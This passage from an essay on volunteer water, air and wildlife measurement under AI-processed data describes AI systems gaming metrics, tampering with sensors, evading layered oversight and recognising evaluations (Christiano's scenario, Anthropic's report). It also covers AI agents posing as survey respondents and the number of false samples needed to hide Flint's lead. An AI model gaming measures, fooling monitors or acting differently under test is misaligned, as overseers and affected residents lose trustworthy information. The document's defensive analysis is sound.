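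AI also took part in these checks. In a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviewed the company's assessment of whether its models might act against people's intentions. METR had free access to Anthropic's models and used them mostly to analyse data. A fault in Claude could therefore have affected both the model being examined and the examination, though neither fact shows that a result was wrong.

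Another limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test.

### Scenarios in which people lose the ability to check

Some AI researchers worry that more capable systems could corrupt the indicators people use to judge them, though their scenarios are hypothetical. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a well-known one. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it is best at goals that are easy to measure. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and a system can reduce reports by discouraging people from making them.

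Suppose a city tells an AI system to lower its 90th percentile for lead in tap water and judges the system only by that number. Replacing lead service lines would lower it, but so would testing homes with copper pipes, which costs almost nothing. In Flint's 2015 data, that choice of homes alone would have cut the figure from about 32 ppb to about 11. If the city forbade this, the system might then find that flushing the taps also lowers the number.

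Officials in Beijing and the English utility's staff found such tricks without AI. Christiano worries that AI will search through far more of them, and that people will eventually need AI to write and enforce the rules against them. By then, there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that the indicators have stopped working.

A fuller version of the scenario describes how this could happen despite sensible precautions. People add cameras, audit the auditors and penalise any system whose results prove false. These measures work for years. Meanwhile, machines design and build a growing share of the sensors, and people understand less of what the sensors record. Some AI watchdogs always report that nothing is wrong and others always report a danger they cannot explain, so people stop listening to both. Eventually the sensors fail or come under the machines' control without triggering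 an alarm. In this version, the author deliberately assumes AI will be harder to control than they expect.

Better prediction would not necessarily help. An AI system could predict what a water monitor will display after each possible action and choose the action with the best predicted reading. Cleaning the water and tampering with the monitor could both produce a reading of 2 ppb. If the system has information that distinguishes the two, people need a way to get an honest answer from it, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a worse possibility, in which the predictor does not distinguish internally between a good outcome and a tampered sensor, so no training could make it answer honestly. The research group calls this an extremely weird situation.

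There are good reasons to doubt Christiano's scenario. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether it is likely enough to worry about, and summarises it as depending on the claim that machine learning favours easily measured goals much more strongly than human institutions do. People have long manipulated targets, and better measurement has sometimes exposed them, as it did in Beijing. The false references in the Deloitte and MAHA reports look like human carelessness, not the work of a system that had learned to deceive people. Critics of a company or government can also use AI to look for manipulation, as Hammond's team did with sewage data.

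The scenario also requires AI systems to control nearly every source of information. A utility's AI system could alter the utility's own readings, but it could not change the water in a bottle that a resident fills at the tap and sends to an out-of-state laboratory. This protection would disappear if people stopped taking such samples, and would be weaker if the laboratory relied on the same AI system to analyse them.

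## What volunteer measurement needs when official data pass through AI

Residents who collect their own water samples can still get a wrong result, or a correct one that nobody notices. Someone could submit invented results to their project or alter figures inside its laboratory, and an AI summary could leave out the residents' findings. No such attack on a volunteer survey of water, air or radiation is known so far. The closest evidence comes from opinion polls and wildlife records, where AI has made false submissions easy to produce.

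### Invented people

Many volunteer projects collect results through a website, as pollsters do, and have to assume that the person submitting them is real. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College tested this assumption with a program that takes surveys while posing as a human (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). Westwood gave the program a random age, income, education and home state for each survey. It recorded its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, paused for as long as a person would need to read each question, and typed with occasional misspellings.

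The AI respondent failed ten of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. It nearly always declined tasks that few people can do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, so its abilities did not reveal that it was an AI.

Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 false respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead, because the race was nearly tied. It would take many more to overturn a survey result that is far from its threshold.

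In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that some survey companies keep long records of each participant's devices and behaviour. They argue that finishing a survey is easier than joining such a company's panel and staying in it undetected, which Westwood had not shown the program could do. One of the five critics works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound.

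Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five tests that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent among workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person. Some of the online failures may have been people pasting in text, so these shares are not exact counts of AI agents.

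The tests detected all six agents that outside experts built without having seen the tests. Another expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that they never detected. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not make money. That should deter people who fake surveys for the fee, but not a company trying to avoid a large fine. 168 false entries would cost about $1,050 at $6.23 each, and that many clean results could have hidden Flint's lead problem if the survey had accepted them online.

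People can also fake data without AI. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who has studied online survey data, described coordinated human fraud as part of a broader problem in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

### Records that look right

Rejecting implausible submissions does little to stop plausible inventions. eBird, a project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, collects birdwatchers' sightings from around the world. Its software accepts sightings of species expected at a given place and time, and sends the others to volunteer reviewers. In 2017 researchers opened 196 accounts for fictitious people and submitted invented sightings. Streby and three anonymous colleagues (2026), in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, report that eBird accepted all 19,295 sightings that were within the expected range,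 but only 27 of 93 that were slightly outside it.

The researchers did this before modern chatbots existed, and somebody could now automate the same work. They argue that eBird must also be rejecting most true but surprising sightings. Their data cannot show this, because all 93 of their surprising sightings were false, and a real observer might have had a photograph or a better description. In a comment posted with *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Alexander Lin-Moore called the conclusions overreaching and argued that eBird's controls had mostly worked when triggered. That is a fair defence of the reviewers, but it does not address false records that never reach them.

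A similar filter on a lead survey could do real harm. If it used Flint's official figures to set its normal range, it would accept an invented reading of 2 ppb and hold back LeeAnne Walters's reading of 104 ppb.

AI can also corrupt an honest record. Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 a real photograph of an epaulet oriole, a South American bird, and asked it to improve the picture. The result looked almost exactly like a red-winged blackbird, a North American species. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* describes this as a sighting that a photographer uploaded, but according to the original caption, which eBird reproduces, the researchers made the altered image themselves.

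Beyond demonstrations, the researchers found several hundred suspect images in three wildlife collections, according to The Next Web. On one of them, iNaturalist, about 1,400 of 610 million images are flagged for AI generation or manipulation, or roughly one in 440,000. The true share could be much higher, because the count includes only images that somebody noticed, and the fakes are improving. *Synthetic Species in Practice* (Anderson, 2026) describes an invented mantis on iNaturalist that was much more lifelike than an earlier one with impossible anatomy.

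Volunteers who photograph a Geiger counter's display could make the same mistake as the birdwatchers. If they use AI to sharpen a blurred picture, the software might change a reading of 0.29 to 0.20. eBird asks contributors to preserve the technical information a camera saves with each photograph, which it may need to verify images later. A radiation project could ask for the original file too.

Projects also need to distinguish sabotage from ordinary mistakes, because a false accusation could drive away an honest volunteer who held the counter badly. *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (2026), a workshop report, lists how to tell them apart as an open research question.

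### Findings that a summary leaves out

Volunteers can take good measurements and send them to an agency where nobody reads them. US agencies must invite public comments on most new rules and respond to the significant comments, and some now use AI to help. National Law Review reports that the EPA's published AI inventory includes a pilot in which a regional office uses AI to summarise comments and draft responses. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), the CDC uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule.

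EPA staff have also used an AI tool to summarise state reports on water pollution, which can be 80 pages long, and to prepare the data for publication. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s EPA Develops New AI Tool to Aid Staff, Not Decide Policy* reports that a person must review everything the tool does. The reviewer will catch an omission only if they also read the original report, because a summary that leaves out a measurement can look complete.

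First-hand experience may be the information most likely to disappear when public comments pass through AI. *DOCKET* (2026) compared the points that AI models and people raised about proposed US rules. About 60 per cent of the AI's points were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of the people's, and only 0.8 per cent of the AI's drew on first-hand experience. *DOCKET* extends this finding to AI tools that summarise comments, though writing and summarising comments are different tasks.

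*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summaries represent people's opinions. It collected 1,000 opinions on each question from people in the US, who also said whether they thought their view was a minority one. Every model represented the minority opinions less well than the other opinions.

These were opinions, but high lead results are usually a minority of measurements too. Half the homes in the Flint residents' survey had 3.5 ppb of lead or less, so the summary "most homes had low lead" would have been true even though the survey had found an emergency. Volunteers can make such an omission less likely by putting the most important number and the legal limit in their first sentence. They should also keep a dated copy and check whether the number appears in the agency's summary.

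Residents who clean their data with the agency's AI could also lose their own high results. A filter that rejects results more than ten times the median would have dropped every home above 35 ppb from the Flint survey. A person should look at every result the software rejects.

### How many false results would have hidden Flint's lead

The residents' survey can show how large an attack would have to be. Of the first 252 samples the Virginia Tech team analysed, 42 were over 15 ppb. Suppose we apply the federal test, which the city fails if more than 10 per cent of samples are over 15 ppb.

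An attacker would have to add 168 invented clean samples, bringing the total to 420, before the 42 high ones made up only a tenth of it. On an open website this would be easy, but the team had sent out only 300 kits. If every kit has a number and the laboratory refuses bottles without one, it can accept at most 48 more samples. Even if all 48 were false and clean, 42 of the 300 samples, or 14 per cent, would still be high.

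The limit is less effective against someone who collects kits before residents do, because each false sample replaces one from a real home. If a sixth of the remaining homes still had high lead, the attacker would need 120 of the 300 kits to bring the share of samples with high lead down to 10 per cent. The organisers therefore also have to know who took each kit, and should be suspicious if one person asks for 40.

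Altering results inside the laboratory takes only about a tenth as many false results. If someone changes 17 of the high results to low ones, 25 of the 252 results are still high, or 9.9 per cent, and the city passes. Numbered kits and honest participants don't prevent this, because the tampering happens after the genuine bottles arrive. A badly designed filter in the laboratory's software could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

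A second laboratory would probably notice the alterations. If it retests 30 of the 252 bottles, chosen at random, it has about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of the 17 whose results were altered, and on average it would include two. Retesting 60 raises the chance to about 99 per cent.

These figures assume that the second laboratory can recognise an altered result. It would recognise a change from 60 ppb to 3 ppb, but a change from 16 ppb to 14 ppb could pass for ordinary variation between laboratories. The first laboratory also must not know which samples the second will test, or it could alter only the others. The safest method is to use split samples, with each sample divided between two bottles before either laboratory receives it.

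Even fewer false results could raise a false alarm. Suppose only 13 of the 252 samples were truly high, about 5 per cent. Adding 14 invented high samples would bring the count to 27 of 266, or 10.2 per cent, and a safe city would fail. The limit of 300 kits would not prevent this, because 48 kits had not been returned.

The organisers could check the alarming results by revisiting only 27 homes. If a high result did not recur, that would not prove fraud, because lead particles break off at irregular times. If 14 of the homes turned out not to exist, or their residents had never taken a sample, the evidence for fraud would be stronger.

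According to Flint Water Study, 101 samples exceeded the team's own stricter threshold of 5 ppb. Hiding the problem under that threshold would have taken 758 invented samples or 76 altered ones. A strict threshold makes a serious problem harder to hide, but a false alarm more likely in a city with ordinary water.

### Ten requirements for a volunteer project

The table lists ten things a volunteer project needs to withstand these attacks and get its results acted on. "Tested" means a real case shows the requirement working, and "inferred" means it follows from past failures or the calculations above. None of the ten has yet been tried against a determined attacker using AI.

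| Requirement | Basis | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept physical samples | Inferred | Storage and careful labelling | The laboratory discards bottles before anyone can question the results |
| Instruments readable without the official system | Tested | Calibration and repairs | The reading disappears when somebody else's server is down |
| Known participants and a closed count of kits | Partly tested | Fewer participants, and a list of names to protect | There are more results than kits, or nobody can reach the participants again |
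| A second laboratory | Partly tested | About 12 per cent more analyses, if it retests 30 of 252 bottles | Both laboratories use the same software, or the first one picks the bottles |
| A decision rule fixed beforehand | Partly tested | The rule may prove too strict or too lax | Nobody can produce a copy dated before the results |
| Copies of raw data in several hands | Tested | More risk to participants' privacy | Deleting a record in one place deletes every copy |
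| Practice and comparison in quiet times | Partly tested | Volunteers' time when nothing seems wrong | Nobody knows what a normal reading is |
| Steady money | Inferred | Influence for whoever provides it | One funder could end the project |
| Legal standing | Inferred | Lawyers and approved methods | Volunteers are afraid to publish |
| An authority or court able to act | Tested for regulators, inferred for courts | Delay, and loss of control over the case | Each office refers the matter to another |

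Washington's blood study shows why projects should keep samples. Its raw data were missing, but stored samples would have let someone repeat the tests. A radiation reading leaves no physical sample, so the nearest equivalent is the original instrument record, such as the counts that Safecast stores.

The best evidence for independent retesting comes from the audit experiment in Gujarat, though repeat measurements were only one of several changes made there. A second laboratory should use a different method if it can, because one that copied Valisure's heated test would have found the same enormous amounts of NDMA.

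Flint's volunteers gave out kits in person, which makes invented participants much less likely. *Public opinion trends in American society* reports that face-to-face interviews almost eliminate worries about false or AI respondents. Westwood likewise thinks polls are probably immune if the pollster chooses people by home address. But no one is known to have tried to flood the Flint survey with false samples, so its defences against that are untested.

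Organisers who know who took part have a duty to protect them, as the misuse of Date residents' radiation records showed. A list of homes with high lead could also interest a landlord or a house buyer. Organisers can reduce the risk by storing names separately from results and letting only a few people connect the two.

Brown's *What is SAFECAST* explains that Safecast's volunteers could check Fukushima's monitoring posts without using the government's network because the group had designed its own detectors. A cheap air sensor may be less independent if it sends its signal to a company whose AI corrects the reading before the owner sees it. The owner should be able to see the uncorrected reading too, even if the corrected one is usually better.

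Readers had to trust that the Virginia Tech team chose its decision rule before seeing the results. A group could now remove that doubt by giving a dated copy of its rule to a library or newspaper before opening the first sample bottle. This matters more with AI, because a chatbot can try hundreds of comparisons in minutes and report only the most alarming one.

Extra copies of raw data helped investigators in Washington, who found high blood lead results in the laboratories' own records that were missing from CDC's. They could not have found the difference this way if the laboratories had kept no copies of what they sent to CDC. Safecast lets anyone download its entire data set, but Streby and colleagues report that eBird keeps no backup of sightings removed from users' accounts, so nobody can later check whether a rejected record was right.

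Volunteers need practice measuring before an accident happens. A group that starts measuring only afterward has no record of what was normal, so it can mistake ordinary readings for alarming ones, as Water Defense did with Flint's chloroform. Safecast holds regular workshops where people learn to build and use its counters, and Brown reports that many participants soon began teaching others.

Comparing measurements when there is no emergency also shows whether an instrument has drifted and gives officials a reason to trust later warnings. The Flint residents' later sampling rounds served a similar purpose by recording the recovery as well as the contamination. Safecast's arrangements have maintained its skills, but no accident on the scale of 2011 has tested them since.

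The main argument for steady funding is what has happened without it. The US State Department, for example, stopped publishing its embassies' air readings. A volunteer group can also lose its laboratory when a grant ends. Several small funders are safer than one large one, especially if the large one is the agency whose figures the group is checking.

Volunteers need a legal right to collect data, publish them and use them in a complaint. A Louisiana law puts that right in doubt for people who use cheap air sensors. Volunteers may also need a right to see official records. The researchers who found unreported sewage spills in England depended on a law that made the water company hand over its flow data.

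Volunteers' use of AI can complicate a legal case. *Challenges in Using AI-Based Citizen-Generated Plant Observations as Forensic Evidence* (2025) describes investigators' growing use of plant observations that volunteers identified with AI. A defendant could challenge the software's identification as well as the volunteer's honesty. Volunteers should therefore keep the original photograph or reading so that a human expert can assess it independently.

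Volunteers need someone with the power and the duty to act on their measurements. In the Volkswagen case, a regulator with strong powers acted on an outside reading, while in Altadena nobody had to. When an AI system helps produce the official figure, volunteers also need a named official who is accountable for it. Otherwise the agency can blame the software, and the supplier can blame the agency's data.

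A group with little money can start with numbered kits, a written decision rule and extra copies of its data, which cost almost nothing. It could then pay for retests of about 30 bottles, since altering 17 results in the laboratory would have been enough to hide Flint's lead problem. It cannot buy legal standing or a willing regulator, so before it starts, it should find out who could act on a bad result.

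### What volunteers cannot measure

Volunteer measurement works only if the harm leaves a physical trace that volunteers can reach. If an automated welfare system wrongly stops people's payments, for example, no instrument will detect it. Each person sees only the letter they received, while the agency has the full record. People can pool their letters and look for a pattern, but someone who never learned they were entitled to a payment has no letter to contribute.

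Volunteers also struggle to detect harms that are rare or slow. Suppose pollution causes one extra case of cancer for every 10,000 people. A neighbourhood of 1,000 would probably have no extra case, and even if it had one, nobody could tell which case the pollution had caused. Residents can measure the pollution, but estimating its effect on health takes medical records from a much larger population.

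Other facts are known only inside an organisation, such as how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving. Outsiders also cannot see an agency's private instructions to its AI system unless the agency discloses them.

Outsiders can sometimes test an AI system that processes official data by submitting information they already know and checking the output, as a chemist does with a spiked sample. The eBird researchers did this with invented birds. Volunteers could do it honestly by sending an agency real measurements and checking whether its AI summary reports them correctly. If they can neither submit information nor see the results, they have to rely on auditors with access, courts that can order disclosure, or employees willing to speak.
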